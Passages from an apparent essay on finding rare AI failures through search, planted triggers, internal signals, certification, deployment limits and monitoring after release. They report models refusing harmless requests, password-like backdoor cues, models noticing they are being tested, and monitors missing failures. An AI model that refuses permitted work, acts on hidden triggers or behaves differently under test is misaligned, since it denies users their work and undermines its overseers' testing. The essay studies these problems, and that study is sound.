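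Searching for failures can uncover cues that random sampling would miss. Murray and colleagues built a search tool that starts from a written description of a failure and a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round it generates about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, and a language model scores the responses. The next round favours features from the prompts that scored highest. When the tool looked for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 of the final prompts for GPT-5.1 produced one, compared with 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded.

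These figures come from the worst prompts the search could find, so they do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A search that finds little is also hard to interpret. For example, the tool found few cases of unnecessary mathematics, and Murray and colleagues say that either the models were better at avoiding it or the tool was worse at finding it.

Srivastava proves that search can't help if the inputs that trigger a behaviour have no pattern. Each query then has the same chance ε of finding one, whatever the tester has learned from earlier queries, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε. Someone could also plant a cue that works like a password, which no feasible search would find under standard cryptographic assumptions. Cues that a model picks up by accident are usually easier to find. Dubiński and colleagues asked about fishing because they knew that the training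 data contained examples about poisonous fish. A developer who knows the training data therefore has a big advantage over an outside tester.

Knowledge of the causal structure can make up for missing observations. In the medical example, suppose the observer and the agent both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who happened to have a blood pressure of 1 are then representative of everyone else. All of them recovered under B and half recovered under A, so B's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the observer can rule out A. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that hidden common causes stop mattering once some further variable is known, and get tighter bounds that still leave a range. If the assumption is wrong, the observer may be confident but mistaken. For example, Model N violates it, and an agent with that model would choose A.

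Inspecting the network could show that a policy registers a cue it has not yet acted on, but such an internal signal may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that the strength of the internal signal they measured on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than for a random direction in the network. But when they strengthened the signal in four models, those models mentioned testing more. A tester who found such a signal would still have to intervene on it to learn what it does.

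She also has to know which cue to look for, and she needs data from real use to find out how common it is. Srivastava calculates that about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, using an internal detector that is right 90% of the time both with and without the cue. If the detector is right 60% of the time, the number rises to nearly a million.

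Instead of extending the tests, a developer can restrict the deployment, for example by keeping the car out of snow. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, offer a way to decide which tasks to allow. They argue that agents usually understand only parts of their environment, and they certify one part at a time. To check whether an agent knows how likely a shove is to move someone, a tester gives it goals that depend only on that probability, P. If its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible on goals with up to n steps, the probability implied by its choices is wrong by at most

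1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 49, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.025. The tester must already know the true probability to issue the certificate. The certificate covers only what the agent knows, and an agent that knows exactly how shoving works may be more likely to shove.

Restrictions work only if the operator can recognise the conditions to avoid. Snow is easy to recognise, but few people would think of banning questions about fishing trips. A recommender could also leave the tested range without anyone changing how they use it, by gradually shifting its users' opinions beyond those the tests covered.

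Some developers therefore keep testing after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reports that OpenAI also monitors its models for misaligned behaviour in use, which takes substantial computing power. In a service with a million conversations a day, a cue that appears in 1 of every 1,000 will appear about 1,000 times a day, so a monitor has many chances to catch failures the tests missed.

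A monitor may catch the behaviour only after the harm is done, and it can miss behaviour that looks harmless in a single conversation. Its records also show only what happened while the protected variable was free to change. To find out whether the policy acted through that variable, the developer has to recreate the flagged situations in a simulator with the variable held fixed.
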